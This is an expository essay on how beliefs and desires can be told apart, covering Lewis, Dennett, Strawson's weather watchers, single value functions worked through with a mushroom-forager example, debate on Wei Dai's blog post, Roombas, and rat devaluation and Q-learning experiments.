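Lewis's version of charity makes more allowance for mistakes. In *Radical Interpretation*, he supposed that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl, and asked how those facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means. He proposed six constraints, four of which concern Karl's language. Another is a principle of rationalisation, which requires that Karl's actions have at least as much expected utility as the alternatives, given the beliefs and desires we ascribe to him.

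The sixth is charity. Karl should have roughly the beliefs we would have formed from his evidence, and roughly the desires our basic values would produce if we had his beliefs, so he no longer has to agree with us. If the walker has spent the morning in a cellar listening to a forecast of sunshine, we should now attribute a false belief to her. Lewis adds that training can affect a person's values too, so Karl may have learned to like raw eel.

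Twenty years later, in *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis said more about which desires are ruled out. In a passage that Elliott quotes, he accepts that there is no arguing about taste but calls "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud" unintelligible. The saucer of mud comes from Anscombe's *Intention*. A gardener may want mud for her seedlings, but a bedrock craving would be for the mud itself. *New Work* also sets a presumption against gerrymandered desires, such as a basic desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, in which case for a life lasting an even number of weeks. Similar presumptions rule out the interpretation on which the walker expects hidden horrors and welcomes them.

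Evidence can defeat these presumptions. Some people crave earth and eat it, and Lewis could accept that they want it, because the trouble they take to get it would be hard to explain otherwise.

It is less clear whether the limits are facts about Karl. Lewis was a realist about mental states and identified them with brain states. Elliott argues that Lewis used the principles of interpretation only to describe what common sense takes to be the normal roles of these states. But the ban on bizarre contents does not describe a cause or an effect. In *New Work*, Lewis says that the constraint concerns the content, not the thinker, and that it is part of what it is for a state to have content at all rather than an assumption an interpreter could choose to drop. A critic might reply that the walker's brain and behaviour fit the perverse interpretation just as well, so nothing about her rules it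 out.

Facts about other people matter as well. Lewis's *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) compares Karl to a faulty pocket calculator. In calculators of that model, a certain circuit state amounts to having a particular number in register 17. In the faulty one, the same state has unusual causes or effects, but we still say the number is in the register. Likewise, Karl might desire fame because he is in a state that normally plays the role of that desire in human beings, even if nothing he does suggests it.

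In 1974, Lewis refused to believe that two different interpretations could both fit all the constraints perfectly. If anyone proved that they could, he wrote, it would only show that we had not yet found all the constraints. He called this a credo, and it is hard to see what could count against it. He accepted some indeterminacy where no interpretation fits perfectly, as perhaps with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. In the postscripts, he adds that if several interpretations tie for best, the attitudes of the person being interpreted are indeterminate wherever those interpretations conflict.

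### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett was willing to accept more indeterminacy than this. What he called the intentional stance involves treating something as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given what it has been exposed to, and what it ought to want, given its needs, and then predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett argued that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way has beliefs and desires, even if it has no separate inner state for each of them. He once heard a programmer complain that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. This was useful for an opponent to know, although no part of the program stored such an instruction.

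We adopt the assumption of rationality as a rule for making predictions, but whether it works depends on what we are predicting. For example, saying that a stone wants to fall doesn't help us predict what it will do.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes indeterminacy as the claim that there can never be a uniquely correct way to determine what someone means and believes. Dennett took a similar view in "Real Patterns" (1991). One friend might predict the walker's behavior by supposing she doesn't mind rain, and another by supposing she never believes forecasts. Each might be right nine days out of ten but wrong on different days. Dennett thought there could then be no deeper fact about which friend had identified her real beliefs. Realists and constructivists about credence also disagree about whether there are such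 deeper facts.

The success of the intentional stance is weak evidence about whether beliefs and desires are separate inside an agent, since we can use it to predict the thermostat's behavior too.

### The weather watchers

Stalnaker, Lewis and Dennett all connect beliefs with action. In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagined the weather watchers, creatures in which this connection is missing. They are rooted to the ground, can't move or make a sound, and have no disposition to do either. Yet they see the sky, form beliefs about tomorrow's weather, hope for sun and feel disappointed when it rains. Milligan notes in *Whimsical Desires* that Strawson uses "action" to mean overt public behaviour, so the watchers may still be able to direct their attention or do sums in their heads.

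On Stalnaker's definitions, the watchers seem to have no beliefs or desires, because they aren't disposed to act at all. He could reply that a watcher who wants sun would clear away the clouds if she could. Milligan thinks this makes it too easy to have a disposition, since anyone with a desire would bring about what she wanted if she could. By that standard, a stone would count as soluble because it would dissolve in water if it were made of sugar.

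Lewis's appeal to normal members of a kind explains how a completely paralysed person can want a drink, because her state makes other people reach for one. It doesn't explain the watchers, since none of them can act. But Lewis's definitions also include a state's causes and its effects on other states. A watcher's belief that rain is coming begins when dark clouds gather, leads her to expect puddles, and ends when the sky clears, so it keeps much of a belief's usual role. Her desire for sun keeps less of its usual role, but it still affects her thoughts and feelings. Strawson thinks the feelings are enough for desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simple version of this kind of theory, in which desiring p means being disposed to feel pleasure when p seems true and displeasure when p seems false.

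Some ordinary desires have almost as little connection to action as the watchers' desires. The encyclopedia mentions wanting a committee to decide in one's favour regardless of what one does. Defenders of action-based definitions can reply that such states are only wishes. They could also say that the watchers have beliefs about the weather but only wish for sunshine.

The watchers are also easier to describe than to interpret. Strawson can tell us that rain disappoints them, but someone who knew only the physical facts about them would have no behaviour to rationalise. She might discover that dark clouds regularly produce one inner state, which produces another that we are supposed to call disappointment. She would need some further reason to call the second state disappointment rather than relief, since no watcher ever turns away from the rain or towards the sun.

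## Can one function from actions to utilities replace both?

Unlike the weather watchers, who have attitudes but make no choices, the foragers do choose, but when choosing, each needs only one number for each action. So perhaps an agent could store a single function that scores its actions instead of a probability function and a utility function.

### One score for each action

The proposed function, V, assigns each action *a* its expected utility, V(*a*), and the agent stores these values without the credences and utilities that produced them. The forager whose credence was 0.8 that the mushroom was edible, and whose utility for death was −100, had an expected utility of −19.2 for eating and −1 for abstaining. Under the proposal, she keeps only V(eat) = −19.2 and V(abstain) = −1.

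She will choose as she did before, because the action with the highest expected utility also has the highest V. If that action becomes unavailable, she will choose the same one of the remaining actions by either method. She doesn't need V's exact values, since any numbers that rank the actions in the same order would lead to the same choices.

This assumes that she has already scored every available action and that she learns nothing new. Suppose a stranger offers to buy the mushroom. V has no value for selling it. If she still had P and u, she could calculate one from the chance that the mushroom is deadly, the price, and how much she would mind poisoning a stranger.

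### Evidence of 11 to 1

New evidence causes more problems for using a single function. Call this forager Ada, and compare her with Bea, who has a credence of 0.99 that the mushroom is edible and a utility of −2019 for death. Both value a good meal at +1 and hunger at −1. Bea's total is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−2019) = −19.2 for eating and −1 for abstaining. These totals match Ada's, so the two have the same V, even though Bea is much surer that the mushroom is safe and much more afraid of dying.

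They now notice a mark on the cap that is 11 times as common on edible mushrooms as on deadly ones. By Bayes' rule, each of them should multiply her odds that the mushroom is edible by 11. Ada's odds rise from 4:1 to 44:1, so eating is now worth (44 − 100)/45, or about −1.24, and she still abstains. Bea's odds rise from 99:1 to 1,089:1, so eating is worth (1,089 − 2,019)/1,090, or about −0.85, and she eats.

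If the odds of surviving are *o* to 1 and the utility of death is −D, eating is worth (*o* − D)/(*o* + 1), which is greater than −1 when *o* is greater than (D − 1)/2. Ada therefore needs odds of 49.5 to 1. She starts at 4 to 1, so she needs evidence of at least 49.5/4, or about 12.4 to 1. Bea needs odds of 1,009 to 1 but starts at 99 to 1, so she needs only about 10.2 to 1. The mark provides evidence of a strength between these two, which is enough for Bea but not for Ada.

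V does put a lower limit on the evidence needed to persuade a forager to eat. With the same utilities for a meal and for hunger, any forager for whom eating is worth −19.2 and who starts with odds of *o* to 1 needs evidence of 10.1 + 9.1/*o* to 1, so evidence of 10 to 1 would persuade none of them. A forager who starts at even odds needs 19.2 to 1, and one who starts at 1 to 9 needs 92 to 1. An agent that has kept only the values −19.2 and −1 can't know which of these foragers it used to be.

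An agent can respond correctly to new evidence without storing its credences and utilities separately. Ada could store each action's score broken down by state, as +0.8 and −20 for eating and −0.8 and −0.2 for abstaining. When she sees the mark, she multiplies the two entries for "edible" by 11. Eating then gets 8.8 − 20 = −11.2 and abstaining gets −8.8 − 0.2 = −9, so she abstains. Each entry is a credence multiplied by a utility, and she never has to separate the two. But she still needs to know that the mark favours "edible" by 11 to 1, which looks very much like a belief.

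### Scoring whole policies

A defender of the single function can also let V score policies instead of actions. A policy specifies what the agent will do after each observation, so a ranking of policies covers all its later choices. Suppose the mark appears on 88% of edible mushrooms and 8% of deadly ones, which gives the ratio of 11 to 1. Before looking at the cap, Ada can score the policy of eating only if she finds the mark. If the mushroom is edible, she gets a meal 88% of the time and goes hungry 12% of the time, which averages 0.76. If it is deadly, she dies 8% of the time and goes hungry otherwise, which averages −8.92. The policy's score is therefore 0.8 × 0.76 + 0.2 × (−8.92), or about −1.18. The same method gives the scores of the other policies.

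| Policy | V for Ada | V for Bea |
|---|---|---|
| Always eat | −19.20 | −19.20 |
| Never eat | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Eat only if the mark is there | −1.18 | −0.87 |
| Eat only if the mark is missing | −19.02 | −19.33 |

V now distinguishes the two women. Ada's best policy is never to eat, and Bea's is to eat only if she finds the mark.

This reply works, but the function may have to cover a huge number of policies. An agent with *k* actions has *k* possible responses to each observation, so with *n* possible observations it has *kⁿ* policies. With two actions, two observations give four policies and twenty give more than a million. An "observation" here has to be the agent's whole record of what it has seen. Ten yes-or-no clues about a mushroom can produce 1,024 different records, so with two actions the number of policies has 309 digits.

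The agent may not need to store a separate score for each policy. In both columns of the table, the first two scores add up to −20.2, and so do the last two, because each score is the sum of one contribution from the case where the mark is there and one from the case where it is missing. If V always has this form, the agent can store *k* × *n* contributions and add up the ones it needs. For ten clues, that is 2,048 numbers. An agent with separate parts needs only 24 if the clues are independent of one another given the kind of mushroom. These are one credence, three utilities, and the weight of evidence for each of the twenty possible answers.

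Keeping beliefs and desires separate also makes it easier to learn and to apply old knowledge to new problems. If Ada hears that death caps don't grow in this wood, she changes one credence and can use the new one to decide whether to eat the mushroom, sell it or cook it for a friend. If she has just had lunch, she lowers the utility of a meal and keeps her beliefs about mushrooms. If she had only V, she would have to revise the score of every action or policy that these changes affect, and V contains no record of which ones they are.

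But some utilities change when beliefs do. The mushroom itself becomes more desirable to Ada when she learns that it is edible. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz derives an agent's utilities from its credences and an "intrinsic" utility function, which covers only what the agent ultimately cares about. How much Ada minds dying would be intrinsic, while how much she wants this mushroom would be derived.

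### Why do preferences split at all?

In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2009) asked why human preferences can be divided into beliefs and values. He wrote that it seems obvious that rational preferences must divide this way, but less obvious why. He saw two puzzles: why our preferences have the mathematical structure of expected utility, and why, given that structure, we represent it as a probability function and a utility function.

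The structure depends on Independence, which is roughly the assumption that your preferences about one possible world aren't affected by what you expect in the others. A commenter objected that someone may prefer a Nintendo to a PlayStation if she is also getting a Nintendo game, but not if she is getting a PlayStation game. Wei Dai replied that she gets the console and the game in the same world, and Independence only concerns what happens in different worlds.

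In Wei Dai's own example, you can have a transparent box with an apple in it or another with an orange. For a penny, you can instead have an opaque box, which contains an apple if a coin landed heads and an orange if it landed tails. He first claimed that nobody who maximises expected utility would pay for the opaque box. He then noticed that you might like apples better if the coin lands heads and oranges better if it lands tails, which would make your utilities state-dependent. Independence does exclude preferring *both* this box and its opposite, with the orange for heads and the apple for tails, to either transparent box. As with the scores in the table, each box's score is a contribution from heads plus a contribution from tails. The two opaque boxes together contain the same four contributions as the two transparent ones, so they can't both score higher than either transparent box.

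An agent could still have the preference that Independence excludes, perhaps because it wants different fruit in different possible worlds. A function that scores whole policies can represent this preference by giving both opaque boxes a high score, but no combination of a probability function and a utility function over fruit can. So the single function can store P and u, though wastefully, and can also represent preferences that don't split into them. Wei Dai had worked out a decision theory that allows such an agent, and he said that the agent can't be described as having a belief about which of the two worlds is real.

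It isn't clear that the agent would be making a mistake. A common argument that it would be is that the agent would become a "money pump", paying for a series of trades that leave it with what it started with. Wei Dai replied that this generally requires circular preferences, such as preferring an apple to an orange, an orange to a pear and a pear to an apple, and that an agent can violate Independence without them. A defender of Independence might instead appeal to Schwarz's rule, in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, that outcomes must specify everything that matters to the agent. If it matters to you what you would have eaten if the coin had landed the other way, then "an apple" and "an apple when it would have been an orange" are different outcomes, and your preference no longer violates Independence. But if we can always redescribe outcomes like this, no preference can violate Independence.

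Wei Dai thought that human preferences satisfy Independence, at least approximately. One commenter doubted that people ordinarily separate beliefs from values. In the commenter's example, someone who thinks global warming is unlikely to cause serious problems, but wants high carbon taxes as insurance, will have trouble explaining this position because listeners take a claim about the climate as a sign of which side she is on. This shows that people often fail to separate beliefs from values when they argue, but it is weaker evidence about how they decide whether to buy insurance themselves.

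On the second puzzle, Wei Dai mentioned Vladimir Nesov's result that any preferences that fit a probability function and a utility function also fit two probability functions, mixed so that neither clearly represents the agent's beliefs. Wei Dai gave two tentative answers in the comments. One was that an agent with two probability functions has to update both when it gets new evidence, while an agent with a probability function and a utility function has to do "half of the Bayesian updating". Ada could save work in a similar way. When she saw the mark, she had to rescale two entries in her table of products, one for each action, and with ten actions she would have had to rescale ten. If she kept her credences separately, she could update them once for all the actions.

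His other answer was that beliefs are easier to share if people start from the same ones. After seeing the mark, Ada has a credence of about 0.98 that the mushroom is edible. A friend who also started at 0.8, and who trusts her, can adopt this number without hearing about the mark and combine it with her own fear of death. Ada's report that eating is worth −1.24 to her would be much less useful. But Bea, who started at 0.99, would take 0.98 as evidence against the mushroom being edible, although the mark was evidence for it, so Ada would have to tell her about the mark itself. Wei Dai suggested that evolution may therefore have favoured people who share their starting beliefs as far as possible and differ mainly in their utilities.

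Both answers give plausible reasons why a separation would be useful, but neither comes with evidence that human minds have one for those reasons. Wei Dai left open whether the split was an accident of human evolution rather than a feature of all rational minds.

He thought the question mattered because we treat beliefs as more objective than values. His example was Coherent Extrapolated Volition, a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which an AI works out what an idealised humanity would want. The AI would replace people's wrong beliefs with right ones but treat their values with much more respect, so its recommendations could depend on what it counts as a belief. Suppose an adviser knows that 985 in every 1,000 such mushrooms are edible. Before the foragers have seen the mark, the adviser corrects their credences to 0.985 and leaves their utilities alone. Eating is now worth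 about −0.5 to Ada and −29.3 to Bea, so Ada should eat and Bea should not. An adviser who knew only V couldn't tell which of them should eat.

A commenter on Wei Dai's post replied that the choice of representation is not very interesting, because it does not affect behaviour. Wei Dai answered that, if so, this seems to be an argument against Yudkowsky's proposal. Ada and Bea are the easier case for the adviser, since they would respond differently to the mark. Taylor's two agents are harder, because they have different probabilities and utilities but always act the same way. The adviser could not tell from their choices which beliefs to correct.

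### Thermostats and robot vacuum cleaners

Commenters on Wei Dai's post argued at length about whether simple machines have beliefs and values too. One suggested that a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, has no clear distinction between them, since it keeps spinning its wheels if you lift it off the floor. Tim Tyler disagreed because he thought we could treat clean rooms as what the Roomba values, and its information about whether it has just hit a wall as a belief.

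Another commenter, who owned a Roomba, objected that clean rooms were his goal, not the machine's. His Roomba could detect an unusually dirty patch and work on it until it was clean, so he was willing to say it had the purpose of removing heavy dirt. But it couldn't detect whether the room was clean, and stopped only when he turned it off or the battery ran out. A model with a better sensor that kept going until it found no more dust anywhere would have had the purpose of cleaning the room.

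Tyler claimed that we can model anything with computable behaviour as maximising a utility function, including a thermostat. His opponent asked what the thermostat's function was, and complained that we could always give a utility of 1 to whatever a thing does and 0 to everything else. He said such functions "look like invisible dragons". Tyler replied that Pythagoras' theorem is a tautology too and is still useful. Another commenter thought this missed why we ask about people's motives. People can do so many things that knowing what someone wants rules out most of them, whereas a thermostat can only turn the heating on or off, and we already know when it does each.

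*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* defines the trivial function more exactly: U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the agent would do *a* after *h*, the whole history so far, and 0 if it wouldn't. A robot that constantly twitches gets 1 at every step, and any other behaviour would get less, so the robot maximises U. But we have to know what the robot will do before we can write U down, so U can't help us predict its behaviour.

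The trivial function also makes beliefs irrelevant to what the agent does, and only for that reason can it fit every agent. Since U(*h*, *a*) is the same in every state, the expected utility of an action is U(*h*, *a*) whatever the agent's credences are. We could say that the twitching robot is certain it is raining, or certain that it is dry, and it would twitch either way.

Attributing utilities becomes informative when we restrict what they can depend on. If a vacuum cleaner's utility can depend only on how clean the floor is, and not on what the machine does, then some behaviour doesn't fit, such as leaving dirt that it has detected in a corner it could easily reach. *Coherence arguments* notes that utilities over momentary states of the world can't capture everything we care about, so this restriction may be too strict for people. It also suggests that if an agent explicitly represents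 the function it maximises, the function is probably fairly simple and will usually lead to behaviour we would recognise as pursuing a goal.

Even an explicit function may be a poor guide outside the usual conditions. *Reducing Agents* describes a robot that plays Connect 4, a game in which players drop pieces into a grid and try to get four in a row. Its program looks ahead and picks the move with the best value, so it seems to want to win. But if you cover the top of the grid for a few seconds as it is about to move, it lets go of its piece and doesn't notice that it has missed its turn. *Reducing Agents* concludes that the robot never had the goal of winning. We could also say that it wants to win and falsely believes it has moved. This explanation would not be ad hoc if the belief helped us predict what the robot did next, such as leaving a gap open because it "thought" it had already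 filled it.

One commenter on Wei Dai's post proposed a test of this kind. Suppose we replace a Roomba's vacuum with a can of black spray paint. An ordinary Roomba would carry on and paint the floor black. An imaginary super-Roomba would work out what we had done and find another way to clean the floor. If a machine reaches the same result despite many different tricks, we can predict a lot from one goal and what it has learned about each trick. The test is most convincing for tricks the designers didn't foresee, because they could have built in a separate response to each trick they did foresee. The same commenter pointed out that we can imagine a series of Roombas, each a little better than the last, so having beliefs and values seems to be a matter of degree.

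The commenters also disagreed about a dog that barks, is prodded with a hot poker, and then barks less. One said that the dog now valued barking differently. Tyler said that it valued freedom from pain as much as ever but had learned that barking leads to the poker. A third suggestion was that the brain connections that lead to barking had weakened, which amounts to a lower stored score for that action and is not clearly a change in either belief or value. All three explain why the dog barks less. But if the dog then sees the man with the poker leave for good, on Tyler's account it has a reason to start barking again at once. If only the score had fallen, the dog would have to bark a few times without being hurt before the score recovered.

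## How do experiments tell beliefs and desires apart in animals?

If a dog barks less after someone has prodded it with a poker, it may have learned that barking leads to pain, or its urge to bark may just have weakened. We could find out which by changing something the dog believes or wants, then seeing whether its barking changes before it can learn anything new about barking. Psychologists have run experiments like this since about 1980, mostly on rats in a box with a lever that delivers food. A rat may press the lever because it wants the food and believes that pressing will produce it, or it may press out of habit when it sees the lever.

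### Two criteria

In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), Heyes and Dickinson defend two criteria they proposed in 1990 for explaining an animal's action by a belief and a desire. Under the belief criterion, the action should change when its link to the outcome changes. If pressing a lever no longer affects how much food arrives, a rat should press less. Under the desire criterion, the action should change when the value of the outcome changes, so a rat that no longer likes the food should also press less.

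Bennett (1991) explains in *How to read minds in behavior* that the problem of the walker who had no umbrella also arises for animals. Each criterion avoids this problem by changing either the belief or the desire and leaving the other alone. An experimenter can do this with a rat because she controls which levers it encounters and what it eats.

The criteria are meant to be hard to satisfy. Heyes and Dickinson think that a credible realist about beliefs and desires must specify when such explanations are unacceptable, as they are for sunflowers turning towards the sun. In an animal's natural surroundings, evolution will have made even its reflexes look sensible. To distinguish a reflex from an action based on a belief, we have to put the animal in a situation where the usual connections don't hold.

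### A food that makes the rat ill

*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) tested the desire criterion in two experiments on hungry rats. The rats earned one food by pressing a lever and got a second food whatever they did. The two foods came on separate days in the first experiment and alternated within each session in the second. The experimenters then paired one of the foods with illness to give the rats an aversion to it. This was the earned food for the experimental group and the free food for the control group. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but no food came.

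In both experiments, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less than the other group. General nausea can't explain the difference, because both groups had become ill and developed an aversion to a food. Later tests, in which pressing was rewarded again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

The main test had to be run without food. If pressing had still delivered pellets, a rat that found them disgusting could have learned to press less even if it had expected nothing in particular from the lever. *Stimulus control of habits* reports that while no food came, rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed as much as rats without one. Although they disliked the pellets all along, they pressed less only when pressing delivered pellets again.

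*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes earlier experiments that tested whether rats stop pressing a lever because they reason, as a person would, that the lever brings food and the food brings illness. If the rats in the 1981 experiments reasoned this way, the illness changed their belief about pellets and left their desire not to be ill the same. In the experiments the paper describes, thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar water in a single session, and the experimenters then injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. Only the rats that tasted the sugar water again before the test pressed less, although one bad experience should have been enough for rats that reasoned this way. They apparently had to find out that the sugar water now disgusted them, a process the experimenters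 called incentive learning.

Thirst has a similar effect. Rats trained while hungry and tested while thirsty don't work harder for sugar water unless they have already drunk it while thirsty. Heyes and Dickinson use this example to warn against trusting a single failed test, since an experimenter who didn't know about incentive learning would wrongly conclude that the rats weren't acting on a desire.

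It is hard to say whether what the rat learns by tasting is a desire or a belief. It explains the pressing as a desire would. But the rat acquires it from experience, and it can be out of date, as when a rat keeps working for a drink that would now disgust it. It seems able to be wrong about how the rat would react to the drink, whereas Hume said that a passion can't be false because it copies nothing.

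Robert Rescorla found that rats sometimes pressed less without a second taste. Balleine and colleagues suspected that this depended on how close the action was to the food. They trained sixteen rats to perform two actions in sequence for sugar water, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Eight rats had the injection immediately after drinking, and the other eight had it six hours later, when it should not have made them dislike the drink. The next day, in a test without sugar water, both groups performed the first action equally often, but the rats injected immediately performed the second action less. In another experiment, all the rats were injected immediately, and half then tasted the sugar water again. The rats that tasted it again performed the first action less than the others did, but the second action about as often. A rat's attitude to the drink therefore affected its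 two actions through different processes.

### Free food and food that runs away

To test the belief criterion, experimenters weaken the link between an action and its outcome, which they call contingency degradation. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* gives the usual measure of the link:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action).

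Suppose a rat has a 0.5 chance of getting a pellet in any minute when it presses a lever, and no chance otherwise. The difference between these two chances, ΔP, is 0.5. If the experimenter adds free pellets so that the chance is also 0.5 in minutes when the rat doesn't press, ΔP falls to 0. Food still follows pressing as often as before, but the rat no longer has any reason to press. Animals press less after this change, according to *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*.

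This result alone is weak evidence of a belief. A rat that tracked only how rewarding pressing and waiting were would also learn that waiting had become just as good. *Controlling one's world* describes a better version of the experiment with marmosets, small monkeys that worked for two kinds of juice. They responded less when the free juice was the same kind they were earning than when it was different. If they had tracked only how much reward they got, the flavour shouldn't have mattered, so they seem to have known which juice each action produced.

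The free juice may instead have made the animals tired of that flavour, which would be a change in desire. *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* uses a design that makes this explanation less likely. During training, one of two actions lost its link to its food. The rats then chose between the actions in a separate test without food.

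Brain damage can make an animal fail one criterion while still meeting the other. *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* cites a 1998 experiment in which Balleine and Dickinson damaged the insular cortex of rats. The rats no longer adjusted when a food lost its value, but they still adjusted when an action lost its link to the food. This suggests that rats have something like the separate parts that Taylor and Conjecture doubted humans have. The opposite result, in which rats adjust only to the change in value, would be harder to get from these tests. A rat that didn't know what the lever produced would fail both, because disliking the pellets can reduce its pressing only if it connects the lever with the pellets.

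Some behaviour fails the belief criterion badly. In an experiment by Wayne Hershberger, chicks kept running towards a food bowl that moved away when they approached and came closer when they walked away. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff replied that the chicks still got food about 30% of the time, which may have been enough to sustain a belief that approaching food is how to get it.

Heyes and Dickinson use the example of a pigeon that had learned that a small light signalled food. They then made the food depend on the pigeon *not* pecking the light. The pigeon pecked and got no food, until the light stopped signalling food and the pecking died out. Food then followed the light again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. If the pigeon had believed that pecking produced food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief, but the pigeon responded by pecking again.

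### A learner that stores only action values

The score that an action-value function gives to an action *a* in a situation *s*, written Q(*s*, *a*), is an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes that action and chooses the best-scoring actions afterwards. Like the forager's V, it combines how likely an outcome is with how good it is. In Q-learning, a standard way to learn these scores, the agent updates one of them after each action:

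Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*)].

Here *r* is the reward the agent has just received, *s′* is the situation it is now in, and max Q(*s′*, *a′*) is the highest score of any action available there. The number α, between 0 and 1, determines how far one experience moves the score, and γ determines the weight given to later rewards. The part in square brackets is the agent's new estimate minus its old one.

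*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates a rat that has to press a lever and then enter a food tray to get a reward of 1. Anything else earns nothing. In a simplified version, each trial ends after the rat enters the tray, and all scores start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 1. On the first trial, pressing earns nothing and leads to a situation where every score is still 0, so its score stays at 0. Entering the tray earns 1, so its score rises to 0.5. On the second trial, pressing leads to a situation where the best score is 0.5, so its score rises to 0.25.

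| After trial | Q(press) | Q(enter tray) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Many | 1 | 1 |

Now suppose the food becomes poisonous, with a reward of −1, and the learner discovers this by eating some in another cage. It hasn't pressed the lever or entered the tray, so neither score changes. Back in the box, pressing has a score of 1 and doing nothing has a score of 0, so it presses. Its scores fall when no food comes, but they would fall just as fast if it still liked the food. An experimenter would therefore find no difference between the two groups, and the learner fails the devaluation test. Even if it had eaten the poison at the tray, the score for entering would have fallen, but the score for pressing would have stayed at 1 until it pressed again.

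A second learner stores a model that records what each action leads to, and separately stores the value of the food. The model records that pressing puts food in the tray and that entering the tray gets the food. When the food's value drops to −1, the learner calculates before pressing that entering the tray would be worth −1 and staying out would be worth 0. Pressing can then lead to nothing better than 0, which the learner could get by doing nothing. If pressing takes any effort, the learner stops pressing and so passes the test. The model plays the part of a belief, and the stored value plays the part of a desire.

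A learner could also fall between the two, storing how much food each action eventually leads to but not the steps in between. It would pass the devaluation test, because it could multiply the amount by the food's new value. But if it found the tray locked on a day when it hadn't pressed the lever, it would still press the next time. So an animal can pass the devaluation test without having a complete model of what its actions do.

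In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the brain uses both action values and a model, and relies on whichever is less uncertain at the time. Early in training, action values are poor guides because a reward takes several trials to affect the values of the actions that come before it. In the table, the score for pressing always lags behind the score for entering. A model can use the same few experiences immediately, but working through its steps introduces errors. After long training, the action values are reliable enough for the brain to use them instead. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off* instead emphasises that planning takes time, which may not be worthwhile once the action values are accurate. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018) give the example of driving home by the usual route, which is efficient but inflexible.

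### Habits

This theory was designed to explain a finding by Christopher Adams. Rats with moderate training press less for food they no longer want, but rats with much more training keep pressing for it. Psychologists call this persistent pressing a habit. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* reports a similar result for mice, in which only the briefly trained animals pressed less for a reward that had lost its value.

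Dickinson argued in 1985 that habits form when an animal stops noticing that its actions make a difference, rather than because of the amount of training itself. A well-trained rat presses the lever so steadily that it rarely experiences what happens when it presses less. If he is right, habits should form sooner when pressing faster barely increases the amount of food, and he reported evidence that they do. His explanation also fits an experiment by Klossek and colleagues (2011), in which young children performed actions to play video clips. Children who had practised choosing between two actions later avoided the one that played a clip they were tired of, while those who had practised one action at a time chose both equally.

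Other results cast doubt on a simple progression from action to habit. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, when the lever's appearance marked the start of each trial, rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session but became insensitive within six. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* describes learning that starts out insensitive to devaluation.

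Researchers have also found it hard to produce habits in people. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that longer training had failed to make people less sensitive to devaluation in five experiments. Laboratory training may be too short, since habits that people already have are easier to find. Butterfill (2022), in *Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science*, mentions a study in which cinema-goers with a strong popcorn habit ate more than others even when the popcorn was stale and they disliked it.

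An animal that keeps pressing doesn't necessarily have a habit. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* argues that many studies reduced the outcome's value too little. For example, smokers who have just had a cigarette know they will want another later, so it may still make sense for them to work for cigarettes.

Even a habit in this sense may not involve a stored score. In the traditional view, which goes back to Edward Thorndike, a reward strengthens a direct connection between a situation and a movement. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, in *Habits without Values*, contrast this with recent models in which an animal with a habit still compares the expected values of its actions. In the traditional view, a rat with a habit presses the lever because it sees it, and has neither a desire for the food nor an estimate of how good pressing is.

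Rats usually press a lever less for a devalued food, but they don't stop altogether. Butterfill calls this a puzzle, because devaluation shouldn't weaken a pure habit, and the rats should stop pressing if they were acting purely on a desire for the food. He answers that one action can have two sources, and *Actions and Habits* (2018) likewise describes two systems whose effects add up. If a rat's beliefs and desires contributed six presses a minute and its habit contributed two, devaluation would leave it pressing twice a minute.

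This makes it hard to tell from behaviour whether there are two systems or one that can be more or less flexible, because two systems in varying proportions would produce the same smooth range of results. Brain evidence gives some support for two systems. Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *Human and Rodent Homologies in Action Control*, link goal-directed actions and habits to different learning processes, which depend on similar brain networks in people and rodents. A habit also doesn't seem to erase what the rat knows, since experimenters have made a habit sensitive to devaluation again by unexpectedly switching the food for a single session.

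### Salt

Approaching a cue can be more flexible than pressing a lever. *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* describes an experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge in which a stick popped out of the wall whenever a rat was about to get a spray of extremely salty water in its mouth. The rats learned to keep away from the stick. The experimenters then gave them drugs that made them short of salt for the first time in their lives. When the stick next appeared, without any salt water, the rats ran to it and gnawed it.

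If the rats had stored only a score for approaching the stick, that score would still have been low, since approaching had never led to anything good. They must have stored something about the salt itself, which became attractive when their bodies needed it. They didn't have to taste salt in that state first, unlike the thirsty rats that had to drink sugar water before they would work harder for it.

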